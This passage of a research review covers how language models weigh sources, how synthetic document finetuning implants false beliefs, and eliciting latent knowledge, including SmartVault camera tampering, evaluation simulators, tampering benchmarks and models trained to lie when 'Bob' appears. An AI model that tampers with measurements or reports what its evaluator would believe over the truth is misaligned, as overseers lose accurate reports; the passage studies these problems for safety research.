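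The network had seen the true meaning of every operator in both versions. It filled in the gap from the most similar known writer, which gave true answers only when truthful writers resembled one another. Joshi and colleagues also found that the network's activity encoded both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever kind of writer it was imitating. They suggest that the network computes both answers and then picks one to match the writer, but they didn't test this by editing the activity.

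The hypothesis would explain how a system trained only to imitate text could still represent which statements are true. It would also make that ability depend on characteristics of the writers. If a group of careful writers shared a mistake, the model would treat them like any other careful writers and repeat the mistake in their style.

### Noise, cues and the reasons for errors

A network can cope with unreliable data without knowing why any of it is wrong, but the jamming gauge shows the limits of this. Averaging many readings removes random errors, whereas a jammed gauge always errs in the same direction. It records wind in 45% of hours instead of the true 50%, and more readings would not correct this. Krestnikov's networks had the same problem when they faced a consistent false rule.

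Training works better when the data include a cue to reliability. If a serial number identifies the gauges that jam most often, a network can learn to rely less on those gauges, much as Pythia learned to rely less on definitions with one tag than on those with another. But it would discount all of a bad gauge's readings, whereas a network that modelled the jamming would discount only readings of "no wind".

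The annotator models have the same gap. In one of REALM's tests, a poor annotator was right 10% of the time and otherwise shifted the answer by a fixed number of places. Reversing the shift would recover the right answer 90% of the time, making this annotator as useful as the best one. REALM has only a single number for each annotator, so it can only reduce this annotator's influence. A full table of error probabilities, like the Q<sub>j</sub> of Platanios and colleagues, could capture the shift but wouldn't explain why the annotator makes it.

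Among the networks trained only to predict, those in Krestnikov's experiment with a learnable pattern of errors came closest to modelling how errors arise. They partly learned the rule that produced the wrong answers, and the correct answer's share fell. Training by prediction rewards a network for modelling the errors but not for rejecting them. The same problem arises with human evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern.

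Repairing the gauge would be a more direct test, because only a network that had learned that jams cause the errors could immediately start relying on its readings again. None of these studies removed the cause of a source's errors after training to see whether the network's use of that source changed.

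## How large language models weigh sources and false documents

A large language model starts with far more information about sources than the small networks did, because its training text includes many remarks about which newspapers check their facts and which invent stories. A model can use its ratings of sources while reading, by giving a claim in its prompt more or less weight depending on who made it. It could also use them during training, by learning less from documents that come from poor sources. Audits of large models suggest that they rate sources moderately well, use the ratings inconsistently when they read, and use them little or not at all when they learn.

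### Rating a source and acting on the rating

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest being GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. Each trial began with a numerical question, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After the model answered, the researchers told it that a certain news site gave a particular figure and asked it to answer again. The figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites were real, and earlier research had scored their reliability.

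A model that took account of the site would change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The researchers measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the size of the change always rises with the site's reliability and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.03 overall, and no model exceeded 0.06. The correlation with the site's popularity was higher but still tiny, at 0.07. Answers differ greatly in size from one question to the next, which could have hidden a real effect. But even when two sites gave the same figure for the same question, the more reliable site caused the bigger change only 51% or 52% of the time.

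Even a good reasoner would score below perfect here, because the model's first answer was already right in more than a third of the trials, leaving no reason for any site to change it. But that surely wouldn't lower the score to 0.03.

To test whether the models lacked information about the sites or had it but didn't apply it, Ashkinaze and colleagues used another prompt that asked them to rate each site's reliability before revising their answers. The ratings correlated with the sites' real scores at 0.41. The size of the revision now correlated at 0.089 with real reliability and at 0.46 with the model's own rating. So the models had some information about the sites' reliability, and they used it more when they had to state it first.

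The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much the ratings affected the answers. The model rated the site in the same step as it read the site's figure, so a figure that looked wrong could have lowered both the rating and the change in the model's answer. A rough calculation supports this. If real reliability affected the answers only through the ratings, its correlation with the changes should have been around 0.41 × 0.46 = 0.19, about twice what the researchers found.

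Larger and newer models were better at a different skill, changing an answer more when the new figure is closer to the truth than the old one. GPT-5 scored 0.22 on this, compared with 0.03 for sources. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that general reasoning helps a model spot an implausible figure, whereas judging a site takes specific knowledge that training may not supply. This is probably not the full explanation, since the ratings showed that the models had some of that knowledge but mostly didn't use it.

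### When the prompt states how accurate a source is

An experimenter can make such knowledge unnecessary by stating the source's accuracy. Suppose a source picks the right one of K options with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. By Bayes' rule, its choice should multiply the odds of the option it names by

r(K − 1) / (1 − r).

With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, and the multiplier is 1. Below 25%, the multiplier is less than 1, so the source's choice is evidence against that option. If the source is never right, the option it chooses must be wrong.

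Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared small reasoning models with this standard in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They asked a model each question hundreds of times, with and without a hint, to measure how much the hint changed its odds of choosing the option the hint named. A Qwen model and a Gemma model both became more likely to choose that option even when the prompt described the source as right 25% of the time or never. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds by about 360, but it multiplied them by about 4.3 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma.

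Describing the source in other ways did little more to stop the models from favoring the hinted option. The hint "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" multiplied the odds of that option by seven or more on average. A third model, SmolLM3, reasoned that the user was probably not an expert, "but their dog is". When the prompt attributed the hint to a malicious actor trying to mislead the model, the odds still rose by about half. Yet when a professor said that the answer was *not* a certain option, the odds of that option fell by a factor of 22 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemma. The models could reject an option when told it was wrong, but they did not infer that an option was wrong when a source that is never right chose it.

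Guo and colleagues suspect that training which rewards a model for going along with hints is partly to blame. They trained a very small transformer this way on an artificial task, and it began to follow a source that carried no information. They had no access to the language models' training, so they couldn't check whether the same had happened to them. If it had, the models' tendency to comply could be hiding whatever they represent about sources. The language models were also small by current standards, with two to four billion weights.

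Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger ones. They asked multiple-choice questions without a hint, then repeated each question with a sentence saying that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, it switched to the wrong option at these rates:

| Model | Stated accuracy 20% | Stated accuracy 50% | Stated accuracy 90% |
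|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's answers depended heavily on the source's stated reliability, while Claude's changed much only for the most reliable source. Qwen followed an unreliable source as often as a reliable one. GPT-5.4 rarely followed any source, and some of its switches may be noise, because the study did not report how often a model switches to the same option after an irrelevant sentence. The models differed too much to support a general claim about whether language models use stated reliability.

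Switching to the source's option can be reasonable even when that option is wrong, because the model, unlike the experimenters, did not know it was wrong. With ten options, as in many of these questions, a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its choice by 81. If the model had given that option a 3% chance, it should now give it about 71%. A model that believed the description should therefore switch, and by that standard Gemma did better than GPT-5.4. But anybody can type that a source is right 90% of the time, and the model cannot check it, so the description is itself uncertain evidence. Ravikiran and Vohra accept that their results do not show whether the models deferred too much or the right amount.

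Their results for experts support a similar point. Models that had first been right switched answers in 41% of cases when told that a subject expert had chosen the wrong option, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had chosen it. Overall accuracy was 85% with a correct expert, 30% with a mistaken one and 50% with an irrelevant sentence. Following experts this readily therefore raises average accuracy if they are right more than about 36% of the time.

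### A track record in the prompt

The best evidence that models can use a source's reliability comes from a test that showed them the source's past results. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a village where two people forecast each week whether the river would rise or fall. The prompt contained a 20-week log in which one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10 times, no better than chance. Six models then rated how likely various claims were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a new river forecast 15 to 41 points higher when it came from the better forecaster.

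Five of the six models also gave more weight to the better forecaster on claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens were behind a summer fever. The better forecaster's claims raised the models' estimates by 18 to 30 points more than the worse forecaster's did. For claims that spirits had caused the same events, the difference was at most 6 points. The effect may have been smaller for spirits partly because the models already gave them almost no chance. When Guan set the story in a world where spirits exist, the gap between natural and spirit claims closed for Qwen but persisted for the other four.

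In another version, the better forecaster said the forecasts came from a river spirit instead of a marked post in the water. The log was the same, but every model gave the forecaster less extra credit on natural causes, by roughly 5 to 18 points. A reader who thinks about how a source comes to be right would do the same, because reading a marked post is a method that could work for other facts about the river. Of the results in these audits, this one comes closest to a model of how reports arise. The drop could also have a simpler explanation, since people who talk about spirits may get less credit on practical matters in the training text.

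The results for the forecasters and the news sites probably differ because the forecasters' record was in the prompt, while the sites' reputations had to come from memory. The basic prompt included no instruction to recall them.

### Conflicting sources and repeated claims

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests how language models choose between two sources that disagree about something the models cannot know. The researchers gave 13 open-weight models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which detail was right. They also invented the sources, so that real outlets' reputations could not affect the answers, and measured how much the answers changed when source names were added to the tables.

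The models consistently ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The newspapers were invented, so familiar names can't explain the preference. This makes it more likely that familiarity doesn't fully explain the effect of popularity in the news-site audit either, and that models treat popularity as a sign of quality.

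When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table, reversing their usual order of preference. A second copy of one person's report adds no evidence, because it repeats any errors in the first. When the prompt instead listed two different users above a single copy of the table they agreed on, the models still favoured the government's. Their answers therefore depended more on how often the text appeared than on how many people reported it.

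What a model says about sources is not always a guide to what it does with them. Schuster and colleagues also asked each model directly which of two kinds of source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons its preference pointed the same way as its behaviour and was stronger, but in 38 it was significantly reversed. An audit that only asks for ratings would miss these reversals. (None of this shows which ranking is correct, since the conflicting facts were equally fictional, and the researchers deny that any ranking would suit every context.)

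### A newspaper's reputation inside a network

All of this evidence comes from models' answers, which don't show how the models are structured internally. A model may represent a source's reliability even if its answers ignore it. If its answers do favor reliable sources, the model may be using one general measure of credibility or a separate learned association for each word like "expert" or "government".

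Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied the internals of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They made screenshots of identical news articles under the names of eight outlets and asked the models whether each outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. The measure was the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no". In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the name moved this measure from +6.3 for the *New York Times* to −4.6 for the *National Enquirer*. The model's ranking closely matched the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news outlets, with a rank correlation of 0.88, though with only eight outlets the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model also made some mistakes, such as ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*.

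A simple probe could separate the four reputable outlets from the other four at every layer, even the first, but it could have done so by recognising their names. Liao and Cao therefore trained probes to predict the credibility measure and tested them on an outlet left out of the training. These probes worked best at layer 19 of 28, where they explained 79% of the variation. The researchers also copied the network's activity from a run with one outlet's name into a run with another's. This had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the layers, but began to change the answer from layer 19 onwards.

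They then edited the activity directly, pushing it in a direction associated with low credibility. For the reputable outlets, this cut the outlet's influence on the answer by 41% while preserving three-quarters of the influence of the article's own evidence. The same direction also worked, at 61% of the strength, on seven outlets that had not been used to find it. This is good evidence that the model represents credibility as a general quantity, since there would be no reason to expect this result if it had learned a separate habit for each name.

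The experiment asked the model to judge credibility, so it doesn't show that the same quantity affects whether the model accepts a factual claim from that outlet, which is what the news-site audit tested. It also doesn't show that the model represents why some outlets are often wrong.

Liao and Cao also report that the outlet's name counted 1.8 times as much as the quality of the article's sourcing, and they treat this as a reliability failure. Their case is weaker than it looks because they asked the model about the source, and one badly sourced article is only modest evidence about a newspaper. The model could read the evidence, since its answers depended on the text and not on the outlet's name when they asked whether the article cited specific sources or records. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the name's influence on credibility by 89%.

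### Learning from false documents

Training on a document does not require a language model to judge the author first. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to study what models learn from false documents. They chose a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and had a language model write 40,000 varied documents that assume it is true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

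A model that repeats a claim may not have internalised it, so the researchers measured the depth of the belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the claim affects related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the claim survives an instruction to reason from first principles, or four rounds of argument with another model.
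- **Internal representation:** whether probes for truth classify the claim as true.

Researchers tested 24 false claims in four classes. For the strictest internal test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained a probe to distinguish true claims from false ones, using every claim except the one it would then classify.

| Class | Example | Could the strict probe tell that it was false? |
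|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Event before the model's knowledge ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Event after the model's knowledge ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |

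The models used the beliefs in tasks, defended them in argument and rarely abandoned them when reasoning for longer, though this was not true of some of the egregious claims. The false law of gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But the same model could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so the false law had not fully replaced the true one.

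When the false claim was only stated in the prompt, the models applied it in their tasks, but many gave it up under pressure. An ordinary truth probe usually classified the claim as true and can't distinguish this shallow acceptance from a lasting belief.

Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but varied documents worked much better for questions about the claim's consequences. This suggests that a model connects a claim to the rest of its knowledge when many different texts use the claim for different purposes.

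### Documents that announce their own falsehood

Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to make their sources look more or less credible. In one version, the claims came from well-known people and institutions, in another from fictional ones, and in a third the documents had no affiliations. The model internalised the claim equally well each time. Replacing technical language with plain language weakened the belief slightly on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

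They then put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also specified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. The model could still interpret the warnings. When the researchers asked whether such a document was trustworthy, it answered no and cited the warning. Even without warnings, the original model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, and it still learned from them.

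The plausibility of a claim, by contrast, made a large difference. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training was a good predictor of how deeply it later believed that answer. The model's prior knowledge of the subject therefore gave it some protection, while information about the source did not.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, where a meaningless tag affected how much a model learned. In that experiment, though, earlier training had taught the model which tag went with correct definitions. Nothing in Slocum and colleagues' training showed that documents with a warning were false. The warning had a meaning in English, but heeding it had never helped the model predict anything.

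There are good reasons for a model to store what a document says, even when a warning calls the document false. The training algorithm rewards the model for predicting the text, and the text gives 450°F despite the warning. False documents also contain many true details, such as who the people in a story are and what the dispute is about. Warnings can themselves be mistaken, since people sometimes call an accurate report fake. And for events after the model's knowledge ends, the documents are the only evidence it has. But these reasons don't justify answering an ordinary question about cakes as if the documents were right. To avoid that, the model would have to distinguish a record from what it describes, in this case "these documents say 450°F" from "cakes bake at 450°F".

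The result changed when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction that listed the false facts, called them false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer believed any of the claims. Slocum and colleagues think the training changed only how the model plays a role. A simpler possibility is that the instruction already contained the facts, so the model could predict the conversations without learning them. But the longer warning also summarised the false facts and did not stop the model from believing them, so the instruction to pretend probably mattered.

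### Training a model to believe its prompt

Finetuning on documents requires new training for every false claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. Each training document followed a tag containing the fact that the document assumed. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted how often the model acted on them as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt.

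The original model, Qwen3-8B, did this in 9% of its answers to simple questions. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000. The model had therefore learned a rule about a source, to treat the tag's content as true, and applied it to facts it had never seen. This fits the explanation for the ignored warnings. In training, the tag's content always helped to predict the document that followed, so relying on it reduced the model's error. However, the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from two public datasets.

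The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from finetuning on a single claim. The model gave them up more often when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, and it was weakest on egregious claims and on events after its knowledge cutoff. Its scores on several tests rose after an added training stage rewarded it for using the facts without citing the tag. Sutradhar and Roger point out that this stage may only have taught the model to stop mentioning where the facts came from.

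They therefore also used a method that translates the model's internal activity into the words it most strongly promotes, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the tag. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, even before the extra stage of training. So the trained model was probably not labelling the facts as false while repeating them, at least not in a form the method can translate into words.

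## Tampered measurements and mistaken evaluators

Researchers can look for signs that a model represents a claim as false if they know the claim is false, for example because they planted it. This is much harder when a system knows more than the people checking it and its records may be wrong without anyone noticing. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a system to report what it believes is happening, including things nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced the standard example of the problem.

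### The diamond and the camera

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the building's machinery using a predictor. This network takes the video so far from a camera and a possible series of actions, and outputs the video that would follow. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose video they would rate highly. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might keep thieves out, while another might let a thief take the diamond and leave a screen in front of the camera that plays a film of the diamond. If both predicted videos show a diamond on its pedestal, people will rate them equally.

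More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a powerful enough search could find ways to fool them all. They would rather ask the predictor whether the video shows what is really in the room. They think it could answer because it predicted the video correctly. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a robbery, the predictor must somehow take the tampering into account.

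The same is true of the weather station. To predict the gauge's readings accurately, a forecaster has to track both the wind and whether the gauge is jammed, because the readings follow the wind only when the gauge is working.

But this argument supports less than it seems to. While the gauge is jammed, a forecaster can ignore the wind and still predict the readings accurately. Similarly, predicting what a camera shows behind a false screen doesn't require knowing where the diamond went. Tracking the diamond helps only if the predictor must also predict something that depends on the diamond's location, such as the picture from a second camera at the exit. The predictor might not even represent the tampering as tampering. For familiar tricks, a heuristic that links a certain command to a picture of a diamond would be enough. Christiano and colleagues accept that real predictors will use such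 heuristics alongside anything resembling a causal model.

### Two reporters with the same training error

Developers would train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. They could train it only on cases that people can label confidently, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases.

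A "direct translator" converts the predictor's representation into human terms. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while people use descriptions such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and chooses the matching description. A "human simulator" instead works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video. If the diamond has been stolen but the video would fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

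They give identical answers on the training cases, so they have the same training error. If people mislabel some of those cases, the human simulator has the lower error because it reproduces those mistakes.

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which wrote the original report, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but its *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. A simulator can earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible.

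Another proposal would penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose thieves put up their false screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports a theft nine times and then a safe diamond, although the tenth robbery hardly differs from the ninth, whereas the direct translator's answers barely change. The proposal can fail if the predictor stores the world as sentences. Inserting "not" then makes a small change to the predictor's internal state but represents a large change in the world, so the direct translator's answers jump.

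The Alignment Research Center wanted methods that work in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if the method would fail on even one conceivable predictor. We can't tell from such counterexamples how often the same methods would fail on real networks.

### Honest answers and true answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, restate the problem using causal models. They write M\* for the true model of the environment and M<sup>A</sup> for the agent's own, subjective model. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y really is y. It is honest if y is the agent's best guess, that is, if for every alternative ŷ

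Pr<sub>M<sup>A</sup></sub>(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr<sub>M<sup>A</sup></sub>(Y = ŷ | observations).

Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee repeats one of their wrong calls, the decision is honest but not truthful, because the referee lacked information. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call. That decision is also honest, but the error comes from the referee's model of the linesmen.

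When neither fault is present, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the agent's observations leave only one possible value for Y, and its regret is low enough under every mixture of local interventions, then its honest answers are exactly the true ones. The proof relies on the theorem that robust agents learn causal models. As regret falls, the agent's probability for the true value approaches one, and once it exceeds one half, the true value is the agent's best guess.

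Few realistic questions meet the condition on observations. At the weather station, when the reading is "no wind" but the trees are moving, the probability of wind is 0.47. An agent with a perfect model would honestly answer "no wind" and be wrong in nearly half of such cases.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even then, because an agent maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it considers most likely. But developers can only reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true.

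### A code reviewer with a blind spot

Friedl and colleagues describe an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. To illustrate their theorems with invented numbers, suppose the engineer approves 80% of snippets that contain a certain timing bug but makes no other mistakes, and the AI can recognise the bug. On a snippet with the bug, the answer "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time and "incorrect" earns it 20% of the time, so the best policy is to call the buggy code correct.

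Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it says what its evaluator would judge true. They prefer this term to "human simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal under every shift. By their theorem on flawed feedback, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

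An agent can learn an evaluator's mistake if the evaluator's most probable verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from the most probable truth. The error rate therefore matters as well as the pattern. If the engineer missed the timing bug only 40% of the time, "incorrect" would earn the reward 60% of the time, so the true answer would still be best. It would also still be best if the engineer made random errors on 10% of all snippets. Similarly, Krestnikov's networks were less affected by random errors than by consistent ones.

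Now suppose the developers discover the blind spot and remove every snippet with a timing bug from the training data. The engineer's labels on the remaining snippets are then all correct, but the AI can earn the full reward either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. These two policies give different answers only after training, when the AI is given code with a timing bug.

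The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. A training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce the evaluation simulator, which the proof constructs as an agent whose goal is to agree with the evaluator everywhere. This agent behaves optimally on the training data, so nothing in the strategy excludes it.

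### How much the theorems rule out

The impossibility theorem depends mainly on the condition of indifference, which means that, for all the developers know, training could output either agent. It follows almost immediately that training may output the wrong one. The theorem gives no probability, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest system 999 times out of 1,000. Networks have inductive biases, and if translating a representation is simpler than simulating an evaluator, training might usually find the direct translator. Nobody has shown that translation is simpler in general. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty.

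The restriction to behaviour comes from the paper's definition of an agent as a map from each shift to a policy, which leaves out the agent's internal activity. A training strategy that also used probes to examine this activity could favour one of the two agents over the other, and Friedl and colleagues recommend that researchers try this. But the strategy would still have to distinguish a representation of what is true from a representation of what the evaluator would think, so researchers would face the same problem when choosing a probe.

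The proof of the theorem about learnable mistakes is weaker where it shows that the agent is dishonest. It's easy to show that a capable agent will give the evaluator's answer, but that answer is dishonest only if the agent's own best guess is different. To show that it is, the proof assumes near-perfect performance under all local interventions, which guarantees an accurate causal model. An AI that was good only at predicting the engineer's labels might never have learned that the timing bug is a bug. It would then be honest in calling the code correct, though from outside it could look the same as a dishonest system.

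Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the true one, and that every question refers to one of them. This leaves out the translation between coordinates and "in a robber's pack" that the SmartVault's reporter has to perform. Dropping the assumption would not weaken the impossibility theorem, since a failure that can occur when the variables match can hardly disappear when they don't. But it would weaken the result about when honesty and truth coincide, because it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if nothing in a system's model corresponds to "the diamond is safe".

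### Datasets with hidden tampering

The first experiments used cases where the researchers knew the truth but hid it from the method they were testing. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues built four such datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a hidden true outcome. In a "trusted" set of easy examples, the measurements always match the truth. The "untrusted" set also contains fake positives, where every measurement is positive although the true outcome is negative. The methods had to separate these from real positives without true labels for the untrusted set.

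| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements | Methods that beat simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves the diamond in the vault | Printed shine, hardness and description of the contents | Four |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really meets its profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | Three |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last condition in a list | Whether an edited version has three properties | Two |
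| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct | Whether it passes each test | None |

In one diamond example, the robber's code takes the diamond and leaves a rock that is just as hard. Other code has altered the vault so that it always prints a diamond's shine and description. The measurements of hardness, shine and description are therefore all positive, even though the diamond is gone. The training set for each version of this task had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted examples, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake positives.

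Roger and colleagues first trained language models with between 350 million and 7 billion weights to predict the measurements, including the false ones. They then looked for a sign of the truth in the models' internal activity. One method used examples where the measurements disagreed. If the hardness test indicates a diamond but the description does not, there has probably been something like a failed attempt at tampering. A probe trained to recognise these examples might also react to successful tampering. This method did best on the stories and beat the baselines on text properties.

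They also trained a probe only on the trusted examples, hoping it would extend to the rest, which is close to the plan for the SmartVault's reporter. On the stories, the probe did worse than guessing because it tended to rank fake positives above real ones. The information was available, since a probe trained on the true labels was almost perfect.

The paper describes the best methods as close to that ceiling on the diamond task in one passage and as not close in another, so their actual performance is unclear. The failure on function correctness is also hard to interpret. The models predicted correctness poorly even when trained on the true labels, and Roger and colleagues doubt that a model needs to work out whether a program is correct in order to predict its test results. If the models never computed correctness, no method could have extracted it from them. The tampering was also hand-made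 in every dataset, and no system was trying to evade the detectors.

### Wrong answers for Bob

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) studies models that give wrong answers even though the correct ones are available to them. The researchers fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors if the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly otherwise, for instance if it named "Alice". They then tested whether linear probes could recover the correct answer while a model was giving Bob's wrong one.

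The probes usually succeeded, especially in the middle layers. Later layers were more likely to reflect the answer the model was about to give. On a scale from 0% (no better than the model's untruthful output) to 100% (as good as in truthful contexts), the best method scored 89%, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. A separate detector of unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing.

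The generalisation to harder questions is encouraging, but the task was easier than the one in the vault. The models had to answer correctly whenever Bob was absent, so training rewarded them for keeping the correct answer available. And because Alice was always right, a probe for the truth would have given the same readings as a probe for Alice's answer. Distinguishing the two would require questions that Alice and Bob both get wrong but for which the model represents the correct answer.

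Later experiments have used other kinds of hidden knowledge. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training data or prompt, but both questioning the model and inspecting its internal activity recovered it. Instead of using an external probe, *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what the first leaves out. The second persona still has to learn from examples that people could label, so it faces the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault.

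### Probes for truth and what they track

If a network had a single representation of truth, researchers could read it directly and would not need to trust any answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for one without using labels. They completed each question with "yes" and with "no", and fitted a probe p to the model's activity on the two versions by minimising

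(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + min(p(yes), p(no))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second penalises a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. Neither term uses information about which answer is true. Changing an answer from "yes" to "no" also changes whether most people would agree with it, so a probe for popular opinion could do just as well.

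When statements are labelled true or false, researchers can at least test whether a probe works on subjects it wasn't trained on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with classifiers given only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. The models' activity therefore contains something that distinguishes true from false statements in both subjects.

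The same probes did much worse when they were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested only on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy was 7% for a model with 13 billion weights and 55% for one with 70 billion. A score of 7% is far below chance, so the smaller model's probe had learned a systematic pattern, probably whether the first number is bigger. When it is, "larger than" is true and "smaller than" is false. This pattern always matched truth in the training statements, just as the two reporters always gave the same answers in the vault's training cases.

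Even a probe that passes every such test might track what people generally say rather than what is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites further doubts from earlier research: signals of truthfulness often generalise poorly across datasets, and in dialogues between two language models, one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a claim was true.

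Some evidence points the other way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to separate what people in a historical period believed from what they thought false. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the models apparently represent what an era accepted separately from what is true. An honest reporter would need this separation, but these models had presumably read modern corrections of the old beliefs. The paper also warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

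Another recent test changed what the models had learned. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on the original Qwen3-32B, then applied it unchanged to versions fine-tuned on text about different "worlds". In pairwise comparisons drawn from 200 ordinary statements, the true statement got a higher reading than the false one 94% to 100% of the time. For all 12 testable targets, negating claims from a model's own world lowered their readings, and negating claims from worlds it rejected raised them. The direction therefore follows what each model has learned to accept, which is the relevant standard for honesty, but a representation of "what my training documents say" would have produced the same readings.

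### Telling the model who is grading

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept that a model will learn to satisfy its evaluator and try to use this tendency. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator's faults. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any used in training, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

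In one experiment, a model with seven billion weights judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit sum was right. Correcting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and wrongly agreeing with it earned s, a score for how easily flattery sways the evaluator. The prompt described the evaluator, with s between 0.5 and 1.5 in training and s = 0 at test time. The trained models wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions and 47.6% after training with shuffled descriptions. The 21.6% average combines six runs in which the method worked and three in which it failed.

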